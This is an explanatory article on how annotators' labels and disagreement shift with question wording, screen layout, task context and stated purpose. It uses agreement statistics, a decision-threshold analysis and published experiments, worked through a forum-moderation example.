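# How task context and unsure options affect annotators' labels and disagreement

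## How labels are collected and disagreement is measured

Data annotation, or labelling, means sorting data into categories so that a computer system can learn from it or developers can test how well a system performs. For example, annotators may mark a comment as abusive, mark a fracture on an X-ray, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. People who label the same data disagree, sometimes a lot, and their answers change with the wording of the question, what they believe the labels are for, and whether they may say that they are unsure. Developers still often treat the labels as plain facts about the data.

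An annotator, usually a person but sometimes a language model, assigns labels to items. An item is a single thing to label, such as a comment, an image or a model's answer. The label set is the list of answers an annotator may choose from, and the instructions, or guidelines, are everything that tells annotators how to apply those labels. Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, compares annotation to a survey, since in both a person sees something and picks from fixed answers. Some annotators are doctors or other specialists, some are students or the researchers themselves, and very many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

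Suppose an online forum has a rule against demeaning people. Its moderators cannot read every comment, so they want a classifier, a program that sorts new comments automatically. Building one requires comments that people have already judged, so the moderators hire annotators. Each comment is an item. The instructions state the rule, explain that to demean someone is to treat a person or group as worth less than others, and give a few examples. The label set has two answers, "breaks the rule" (the annotator flags the comment) and "does not break the rule" (the annotator passes it). Because there is no third answer, the task is a forced choice. "Thanks, that fixed my printer" is easy to label. "That's a stupid argument" is harder because it insults an argument and perhaps also the person who made it. "Typical of people from that part of town" might express contempt for a group, or it might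 only be a comment about how they park.

Projects usually give each item to several people and then combine their answers, a step called aggregation. If three of five annotators flag "That's a stupid argument" and two pass it, a majority vote labels the comment as rule-breaking and discards the two dissenting answers. A soft label keeps them as a probability distribution over the labels, here 0.6 for "breaks the rule" and 0.4 for "does not break the rule". A comment that all five annotators flag would get 1.0 and 0, whereas a majority vote would give both comments the same label. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe the single winning label as the longstanding practice in machine learning and warn that it tends to follow the largest groups among the annotators. Whether projects should remove disagreement at all is disputed.

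The number of votes a label needs also affects how closely annotators' labels match a model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five annotators per item assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. They then compared the results with themes that GPT-4 had proposed and these annotators had not seen. For the same set of annotations, the annotators' labels covered 40% of GPT-4's when a label needed at least three votes, 24% when it needed at least four and 8% when it needed all five.

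The forum's moderators would use most of their labels to train the classifier, which means adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They would hold some back for evaluation, to count how often its outputs match people's labels on comments it wasn't trained on. A wrong label in the training data makes the classifier worse, while one in the evaluation data makes a good classifier look bad or a bad one look good.

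Preference data are a variant in which each item is a pair of outputs and the annotator picks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train chatbots to give answers that people like, and to rank systems. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for instance, annotators saw two user interfaces for the same query and chose one or a tie. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the result.

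### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most projects want to check whether their annotators are labeling in the same way. Say two of the forum's annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 comments.

| | Ben flags | Ben passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 20 | 10 |
| Ana passes | 10 | 60 |

They gave the same answer on 80 comments, so their raw agreement is 0.80. That sounds good, but two people who never read the comments would also agree fairly often, simply because most comments get a pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Ana flagged 30 comments out of 100, and so did Ben. Had each of them scattered those 30 flags at random, both would flag a given comment with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and both would pass it with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

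κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers commonly call a value around 0.5 moderate. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* reports 0.525 for its preference judgements, using Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's but allows more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, another related measure, also works when some answers are missing.

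Correcting for chance lowers the score most when one label is rare. On a politer forum, Ana and Ben might both flag 2 comments, both pass 78 and again disagree on 20, with each flagging ten that the other passes. Raw agreement is still 0.80. But each has now flagged only 12 comments, so chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. Nearly all of their agreement is on harmless comments, and they seldom flag the same comment.

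A low agreement coefficient also needs careful interpretation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited how papers on language processing describe their annotators. Two readers gave the same answer 88.7% of the time on whether a paper discussed the annotators' nation of origin, yet Krippendorff's alpha was −0.05. Hardly any papers gave this detail, so a handful of differences can change alpha a lot. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the low value to this instability rather than to real disagreement. It is safer to check the counts in the table as well as the coefficient.

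Kappa does not show why people disagree. Suppose Ana had flagged all twenty disputed comments in the first 100 and Ben had passed them all. Ana would then have flagged 40 comments in total and Ben 20. Chance agreement would be 0.56 and kappa about 0.55. That is only slightly higher than before, so a moderator who saw only the two kappas would not notice that Ana now flags twice as many comments as Ben.

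Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several possible sources of error. An item may be hard for everyone, an annotator may have a stable leaning, or an annotator may be tired when labeling. They also allow that the right label on a subjective task may differ from one annotator to another. A single agreement figure combines all of these effects. The moderators can't tell Ana's considered reading of a comment from a momentary lapse with only one round of labels, so they would have to show her the comment again.

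High agreement does not mean that the labels are right, either. In another arm of their experiment, Schroeder and colleagues pre-highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels on the annotators' screens. The share of suggestions that all five annotators assigned rose from 8% to 38%. The annotators had all seen the same suggestions and mostly accepted them. When the suggestions appeared as a line of text instead, the researchers graded GPT-4 against the resulting majority labels. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, even though its own labels had not changed.

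### Task context and item context

Annotators often know or guess more than what is in the text they are labeling. Item context is information about the item, such as its author or the surrounding conversation. Task context is what annotators know about the job: its purpose, how someone will use the labels, and what consequences follow. On the forum, "the author is teasing her brother" is item context, and "we suspend people whose comments you flag" is task context. Either can change the label an annotator gives the same comment, but the literature does not always distinguish them. Fleisig and colleagues, for example, call both task context. They observe that annotators seldom get much of either.

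Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment on item context, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They began with two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Tweets whose vocabulary was closer to African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, were more often labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier they trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white users.

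That pattern could come from the tweets themselves or from how they were labelled. To investigate, the researchers showed 1,351 tweets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected five answers per tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which a statistical model had estimated from the words, and a prompt to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The instructions for a third group encouraged them to consider the author's likely race directly. All workers answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

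For tweets in African American English, these were the shares of "yes" answers:

| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect hint | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and race hint | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both hints lowered the average rating of whether a tweet could offend anyone, by more than chance would explain. Only the race hint had a clear effect on workers' ratings of whether the tweet offended them personally. The tweets were identical in every condition, so part of the link between dialect and offensiveness must come from the labelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) interprets the result the same way.

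It is less clear whether the labels given after a hint are correct. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), adds that hints about an author can reinforce an annotator's biases. The forum's moderators could reasonably conclude that author information matters and still be unsure whether to show it to annotators.

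The same experiment shows that kappa can differ even when raw agreement is similar. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time about offence to anyone and 74% of the time about offence to themselves, but the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30, respectively.

### The same tweets on different screens

Labels can change even when annotators get the same items and definitions and no extra information. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific and had them label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts. Three annotators labeled each tweet in each layout, and everyone read the same tutorial.

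| Screen layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

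The hate speech rate varies by 6.7 percentage points and the offensive language rate by 7.4. In 10,000 labels, the first gap would mean a difference of about 670 hate speech flags caused by how the labels were collected, not by the tweets. Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the performance and predictions of models trained on them.

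It is unclear why the layouts gave different results. People who see both labels on one screen may tick one and move on, or may dwell on the contrast between hate speech and mere offensiveness. People who go through fifty tweets and then go through the same fifty again may get tired. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, as its authors say.

In an earlier experiment that Beck and colleagues published in 2022, 46.6% of tweets got the hate speech label when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Both order comparisons in the 2023 table show a difference in the same direction, but of less than two percentage points. The one-screen layout had less consistent results, with the highest rate of offensive language labels in 2022 and the lowest in 2023. Overall, there is good evidence that layout affects labels, but not enough to predict how a given layout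 will affect them on a new task. Kern and colleagues also chose their tweets to include many that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the shifts would probably be smaller on a forum where most comments are easy to label.

The researchers then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a small, early language model that was a standard tool for classifying text at the time, so the exact scores are now out of date. The differences between layouts were modest. On test labels from all five layouts together, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The one-screen layout, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks, had the lowest score for offensive language.

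The source of the test labels also affected performance, and on a second measure it mattered more than the source of the training labels. If a developer collects all the test labels with one layout, the performance scores therefore partly reflect that layout.

In the closest thing to a replication, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. Label rates again varied with the design, but the pattern differed from the human one. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by about 6 points among people and raised it by nearly 3 among the models.

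Reiter and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2023 human labels, without recruiting new annotators. They calculate that the five layouts make the estimated rates 13 to 15 times as variable as one would expect from sampling 3,000 tweets alone. They did not train classifiers, and they leave to future work whether such shifts carry over to models trained on the labels.

Someone who downloads a finished dataset can rarely check how its labels were collected. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers gave the number of items for 86% of the tasks, but only 34% of the tasks had released instructions complete enough for someone else to repeat the work.

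## Asking for a fact or for a judgement

The forum's moderators could ask annotators a factual question, such as "Does this comment insult a person or group?", and then apply the rule themselves by removing any comment that contains an insult. Or they could show annotators the rule and ask a rule question, "Does this comment break the rule?" The factual question seems to require less judgement, and the moderators can reuse the answers if they later rewrite the rule. If the rule forbids only insults, both questions should pick out the same comments.

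In the main experiment on this subject, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to say that an item had the features a rule forbids than to say that it broke the rule. Their paper, *Judging facts, judging norms*, calls answers to factual questions "descriptive" labels and answers to rule questions "normative" labels.

### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote four rules, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule names three features, and an item breaks the rule if it has any of them.

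| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets (dogs) | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

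For each setting, they took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Twenty workers answered each question about each item, giving 40,000 judgements per question in each setting. No worker answered both kinds of question about the same setting.

The factual group said yes or no to each of the three features. They did not see the rule or any hint that one existed. The researchers then applied the rule to their answers, counting anyone who said yes to at least one feature as having found a violation. The rule group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

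On the forum, twenty annotators might answer factual questions about the comment "That's a stupid argument". Eight say that it insults a person, and two others say that it expresses contempt for a group. Ten annotators have therefore said yes to at least one question, so the comment gets a violation score of 0.50. Another twenty read the rule, and seven of them flag the same comment, for a score of 0.35, which is 15 percentage points lower.

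In all four settings, the factual answers produced more violations than the rule answers. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Items with gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in those averages. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets.

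Part of this could arise because annotators asked about each feature have several chances to say yes, while a single question about the rule gives only one. If an annotator has an independent 10% chance of saying yes to each of three doubtful features, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and one yes is enough. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

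The researchers also tested each item separately. Each item had only twenty answers to each question, so a borderline item needed a gap of about seven votes to be distinguishable from chance. By this standard, 37.8% of meals and 3.5% of comments got different labels under the two questions, with clothing and pets in between. Differences were more frequent among contentious items, where at least 20% of the factual answers were in the minority. For meals, the share rose to 63.3%.

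The results for comments are weaker, which matters for the forum. The tests on individual items used the usual 5% cut-off, so they could pick out up to 5% of items even if the question made no difference. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different labels, which is no evidence that any particular comment was affected. The evidence for an effect on comments is the average gap. Significantly different labels were more common among comments that people mostly agreed about (4.91%) than among comments overall, so the differences were not concentrated in contentious comments.

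The researchers also chose items that arguably contained at least one forbidden feature. As with the disputed tweets in the screen-layout experiment, this choice probably made the average gap larger than it would be on an ordinary forum.

### Models trained on the two kinds of answer

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them all on held-out rule answers. They used ResNet-50 for the photographs and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, for the comments. Both models are now out of date.

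The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate in every setting, and they wrongly reported violations more often. Switching from rule labels to factual ones reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from factual to rule labels improved ALBERT's accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT and keeping the factual labels improved it by only 2.12%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and the gap was not statistically significant in every test.

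The researchers calculated these scores using the rule answers as the answer key. If they had used the factual answers instead, the classifiers trained on rule answers would probably have seemed too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human judgement should match what people say when they judge. That is reasonable, but reproducing human judgement is a choice of goal. The researchers leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first and apply the rule mechanically or to reach a verdict and then give reasons for it. They point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact.

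Newer work tests models that read the policy itself. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) is a benchmark of how models that handle both images and text reason from moderation rules to decisions. Its annotators split policies into individual rules and record how those rules interact, such as when one overrides another. A model that can read a policy may need fewer labelled examples for training. Its developers still need human answers to test it against, so they must also choose whether to ask annotators for a fact or a judgement.

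### What the context control showed

People who read a dress code also learn that the clothes are for an office or a school. A skirt that looks short for the office may look ordinary for a party. Perhaps the gap arose because the factual group didn't know the setting.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked this with another group, who answered the same factual questions with a little context added. For clothing, the instructions gave the aim as evaluating whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The context for meals was whether they were "healthy and wholesome", for dogs whether they would be out of place in small indoor spaces, and for comments whether they were "respectful". This group did not see the rule either.

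Context did not significantly change the factual answers on average for meals (p = 0.22) or pets (p = 0.08). In all four settings, the factual answers given with context still differed significantly from the rule answers. A lack of context therefore does not explain the gap between factual and rule answers, least of all for meals and pets, where the gap was widest.

The results for clothing and comments are harder to interpret because context did shift the factual answers on average, but the article's main text does not give the direction. For comments, the share of items whose labels differed significantly from the rule labels rose from about 4% to 10% once the factual group had context, which suggests that context moved some labels further from the rule labels. Perhaps "respectful" set a higher standard than the rule did, since a comment can be disrespectful without containing a threat,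 an obscenity or a slur. The clothing comparison deserves extra caution because the researchers did not collect its context labels alongside the others.

Fleisig and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the experiment, citing it as evidence that telling annotators how their labels will be used changes their judgements. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the experiment's senior author, likewise says in MIT News' *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023) that people would label features differently if they knew that the features would be used to make a judgement.

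The experiment does not establish that, because the rule group differed from the factual group in several ways at once. Besides knowing what their answers were for, they read a rule, gave a verdict on it, and chose features as reasons for that verdict. The context group answered the factual question with some idea of the purpose, and their answers for meals and pets barely changed. But the hint they received was mild and mentioned no rule, decision or consequence for anybody. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if the forum kept its factual question and added "we delete comments that you mark as insulting".

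Some other explanations look less likely. On a subsample of items, the researchers asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and found no significant difference. Whether people marked the features before or after giving their verdict made no significant difference either. This second result is also evidence against the idea that people reach a verdict and then adjust the facts to fit, an effect psychologists have found in studies of more complex legal cases.

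### The decision threshold

Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The article suggests that annotators may want to be more certain before they report a violation because a mistake could harm someone, whereas wrongly reporting fried food in a photograph only misdescribes the meal. They may therefore label close calls as non-violations.

Decision theory has a standard way to express this. Say that an annotator thinks a comment breaks the rule with probability p. A false alarm is a flag on a comment that does not break the rule, and a miss is a pass for one that does. If correct answers cost nothing, the expected costs are:

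cost of flagging = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

cost of passing = p × cost of a miss

Flagging is the cheaper choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Solving for p gives the decision threshold, which is how probable a violation must seem before the annotator should flag it:

flag if p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, it rises to 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If a miss is three times as bad, it falls to 0.25. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for classifiers and gives an example where it is below 0.5. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much more by paying out on a fraud than by annoying a customer.

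Here is what the thresholds would do to four comments on the forum, with made-up probabilities:

| Comment | Probability that it breaks the rule | Equal costs (0.5) | False alarm three times as costly (0.75) | Miss three times as costly (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed my printer" | 0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "That's a stupid argument" | 0.40 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "Typical of people from that part of town" | 0.60 | Flag | Pass | Flag |
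| "People like her are worthless" | 0.97 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, flagging the remark about the part of town has an expected loss of 0.40 × 3 = 1.2, and passing it has an expected loss of 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. An annotator who thinks the remark probably breaks the rule should therefore still pass it. Two annotators can also read the remark the same way and label it differently, because one worries more about censoring a harmless remark and the other about leaving an insult on the page.

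This account predicts no change on clear items and a shift towards leniency on doubtful ones, which is roughly what happened with meals. It fits the comments less well, since labels for contentious comments did not change more often than labels for the rest. The size of the gaps is also puzzling. A false alarm about a meal keeps a dish off a school menu, while a false alarm about a comment silences someone, yet the gap for meals was at least twice as large. Differences in how vague the features are might explain this, but the experiment did not vary vagueness separately.

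The more basic difficulty is that Balagopalan and colleagues did not ask annotators how sure they were or vary what would happen to the person who wore the skirt or wrote the comment. The same pattern would appear if "obscene" meant something stronger to a person deciding whether a comment can stay up than to a person describing it. In that case, the rule question would lower p without moving the threshold. The moderators could try to separate the two explanations by asking annotators for a probability along with each label. If annotators report the same probabilities under both questions but flag less under the rule, the threshold has moved.

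Better evidence on whether people adjust their thresholds when the stakes change comes from a very different task. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, showed 319 people two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and asked which square had more. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points for one side and one point for the other. To earn the most, a person should pick the one-point side only when at least 75% sure of it, the same threshold as in the example where false alarms are worse than misses.

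Participants leaned in the right direction but not nearly far enough. On a scale where 0 means no lean towards either side, the best lean was about 0.67 to 0.74, and the median participant's was between 0.19 and 0.30. Very roughly, they behaved as if the probability threshold were about 0.6. They came much closer to the best lean when the researchers told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, so the difficulty seems to lie more in responding to payoffs than in leaning towards one side.

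The participants in that experiment judged dots rather than insults, and their wrong answers could not hurt anyone. Still, the result is a reason to treat the formula as a standard for what annotators ought to do if they weigh errors as the forum does, and not as a prediction of what they will do. If the moderators want a threshold of 0.75, they cannot count on annotators to arrive at it by thinking about fairness.

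### Whose standard annotators apply

Rewording the question from fact to rule still leaves annotators to decide what counts as demeaning, and they may use their own sense of the word or the forum's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a project should choose deliberately between inviting annotators' own beliefs, as an opinion survey does, and asking them all to apply one definition set out in the instructions. They call the first approach "descriptive" and the second "prescriptive". Confusingly, Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for factual questions.

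Their experiment used 200 tweets that an earlier project had labelled for hate speech. They picked only tweets on which one of the three original annotators had disagreed with the other two. The majority had labelled half of these tweets hateful and the other half not hateful. Sixty British workers from Mechanical Turk, randomly split into three groups of twenty, labelled all 200 tweets.

| What annotators got | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
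|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first group had instructions to ignore what other people might think, and the group with detailed guidelines had instructions to set aside their personal feelings.

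The middle row is the most useful for the forum. Those annotators got a question about criteria and a definition, which said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to that group. They agreed with one another no more than the people who gave their personal feelings did, and the tweets that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. Evidently, people given an objective-sounding question and a one-sentence definition still fell back on their own views. The forum's instructions are much like this, with one sentence on what demeaning means and a few examples.

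The jump to 0.78 is probably due mainly to the detailed guidelines, but the group that received them also read a sentence about wanting objective judgements, which the short-definition group's prompt did not include. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, on tweets chosen because they were disputed. High agreement also does not show that the guidelines were good.

Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's approaches as factual in their own sense, since nobody in that experiment judged whether a post broke a platform's policy. "Does this post meet the criteria?" is close to the border, but the distinction is sound, and it means that the moderators have two separate choices to make:

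| | The annotator's own standard | The forum's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | "Do you find this comment demeaning?" | "Does this comment treat a person or group as worth less than others, as defined below?" |
| Rule question | "Do you think a forum should forbid this comment?" | "Does this comment break our rule, as set out below?" |

The studies of the two choices also measured different outcomes, with Balagopalan and colleagues measuring how many items people flag and Röttger and colleagues measuring how much people agree. Neither experiment varied both choices, so they don't show whether detailed guidelines would shrink the gap between factual and rule answers. It seems plausible that they would, because a guideline that specifies exactly how short a skirt is too short leaves less room for the benefit of the doubt.

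Many datasets mix the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English-language datasets of abusive text and judged that five clearly followed one approach, four leaned towards one, and two fitted neither. The instructions for one of those two, which supplied the tweets for their experiment, combined a brief definition with elements that call for personal judgement, such as the author's intent. Labels from mixed instructions are hard to use because they are neither a proper survey of opinion nor the result of applying a single standard.

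### Choosing the question

If the forum wants a classifier that removes comments under its rule, annotators should judge whether each comment breaks the rule, using the forum's definition and plenty of worked examples. They can then mark the features that led to their judgement, so that moderators have reasons to show a user who appeals. This takes more time and money. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the rule task took longer, and they paid annotators slightly more for it. Detailed guidelines also take time to write and learn.

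Factual questions make sense when a person makes the final decision and the software only flags passages to review. They also suit a forum that expects to change its rules often, or several forums that want to share one dataset. The moderators should then check whether the factual answers can replace rule answers. They could collect factual answers from some annotators and rule answers from others on the same 300 comments, then compare the two sets. If the factual answers imply 90 violations and the rule answers 66, the factual labels are too strict for automatic removal. The comments where the two sets differ will often show why. For example, most of them might insult an argument, in which case the factual question should have asked about insults to people.

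Factual labels are not always a poor substitute for a judgement. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) tested whether a dataset's existing violence labels could replace a reviewer's decision. One annotator reached a decision on 97 of 100 clips and matched the labels on 97.9% of those, with a kappa of 0.95. A second annotator matched the labels on all 48 clips they decided. The sample is small, and these figures exclude the five "unsure" answers, which are probably the clips where a gap would appear. Whether a video contains a shooting is also much clearer than whether a dog is large.

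A forum that already has a large set of factual labels can still use them. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend at least testing the classifier on rule answers from the setting where it will be used, since otherwise its excess flags will not show up as errors. They also propose further training on a small number of rule answers, which they had not yet tried. Raising the number of votes a comment needs is cheaper but unreliable. The gap in their data persisted across a range of cut-offs, and the share of annotators who see a feature is not the probability that a comment breaks the rule.

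If the moderators are still writing the rule, or want to know how members would react to a decision, they should ask people for their own views. Röttger and colleagues warn that this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, drawn from the group whose opinion matters, which here is the forum's members. Reducing their answers to a majority vote would discard the minority views that the moderators need to see.

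The moderators should publish the exact wording of whichever question they choose with the labels. Later users can then tell whether annotators judged if the rule was broken or only reported features from which a script worked out the answer.

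## Telling annotators what the labels will be used for

Once the forum's moderators have settled on a question, they have to decide how much to tell annotators about why they are asking it. They could say nothing, or they could add a sentence to the instructions, such as "We will use your labels to train a filter that removes comments breaking this rule."

Telling annotators what the labels will be used for could make the question clearer, since they would know what a flag leads to. It could also make them work harder, because the job seems more worthwhile. But it could lead them to choose labels that produce the outcome they want. If the labels will train a filter for a forum, for example, an annotator who thinks the forum deletes too much might approve a comment that she believes breaks the rule. Clearer questions and more effort should improve the labels, but labels chosen for their outcome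 reflect what annotators want the filter to do.

An annotator who is steering might let a clear violation through, whereas a high decision threshold affects only doubtful comments.

### Clarifying the question

Annotators say they want to know the purpose of their work. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, collecting 207 responses and dropping 59 as spam or incomplete. Workers often found sentiment analysis and subjective ratings confusing. When asked what extra information would help with such questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% context and 34.9% the platform where the labels would be used.

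Huang and colleagues conclude that explaining how labels will be used significantly helps workers understand a task and label it well, but their survey only measured what workers wanted, and people can want information that makes no difference to their answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe the result more carefully, as workers' belief that knowing the purpose would help. To measure a gain, researchers would have to tell a random half of the annotators the purpose and check whether their labels were more accurate. The context control by Balagopalan and colleagues comes closest to this experiment, but it did not measure accuracy.

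There is better evidence about a related kind of help, telling people how their answers will be interpreted. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on preference data. The training algorithm has to assume something about why people choose as they do. If the assumption is wrong, the system learns the wrong preferences even from honest answers.

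Participants compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route across a grid. Each move costs a point, each coin earns a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Here is an invented pair of paths that both start six moves from the destination:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Three moves away from the destination | Three moves towards it |
| Coins collected | 2 | 0 |
| Points so far | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
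| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible final score | −1 + 50 − 9 = 40 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |

Path A is better if we count the points earned so far, which researchers call partial return, but path B reflects better decisions. The best possible score from the start is 44, and path A has given up 4 of those points while path B has given up none. Researchers call this loss regret. People who are asked only "Which path do you prefer?" aren't told whether to judge by partial return or by regret.

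The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one reading or the other. The strongest was to show each path's partial return or regret on the screen. With about 40 people per group, this shifted answers towards whichever figure people saw. Training people to calculate one of the figures also shifted their answers, in groups of ten who each judged 50 pairs. When people trained on the delivery game were tested on a different game, the partial-return training carried over but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect participants were tired by then, since regret is harder to calculate.

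Rewording the question did much less. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards partial return, and asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted answers in the intended direction, and one significantly shifted them towards a reading the researchers had not intended.

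Each group had nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results more than the p-values reflect. Closer conformity also did not always help the algorithm. It found good routes more often with answers from people trained on regret than with the control group's answers, but it did worse with answers from people trained on partial return.

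Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave participants a way of answering rather than a reason for the task, but their example suggests when a purpose statement might clarify something. If one of the forum's annotators believes that a flag sends a comment to a moderator and another believes that it deletes the comment, they could read "That's a stupid argument" identically and still label it differently. The statement "The filter will delete flagged comments without a moderator seeing them" makes clear what a flag does, while "Your labels will support research into online conversation" does not, although it also states a purpose.

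### Getting people to work harder

The best evidence about effort comes from *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012), a field experiment with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India. The workers were paid to mark cells in medical images and did not know that they were in an experiment. Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group that it was helping cancer researchers identify tumour cells. They asked the second group to look for "objects of interest" and did not explain why. The third group got the same instructions as the second, but was also told that its work would be discarded, although it would still be paid.

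Everyone had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz before starting. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and they could stop after any image. Each image contained 90 cells whose positions the researchers knew, so they could measure accuracy by how close each click came to the centre of a cell.

| | Cancer research | No explanation | Work discarded |
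|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Compared with no explanation, the cancer research message increased the share of people who took part and the share who labelled at least five images. It had no clear effect on accuracy, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the main analysis (which counts every image rather than averaging by worker) that could easily be due to chance. The message that the work would be discarded lowered accuracy by 7.2 points in the same analysis. It did not clearly reduce how many images people labelled, and its effect on participation was borderline (p = 0.057).

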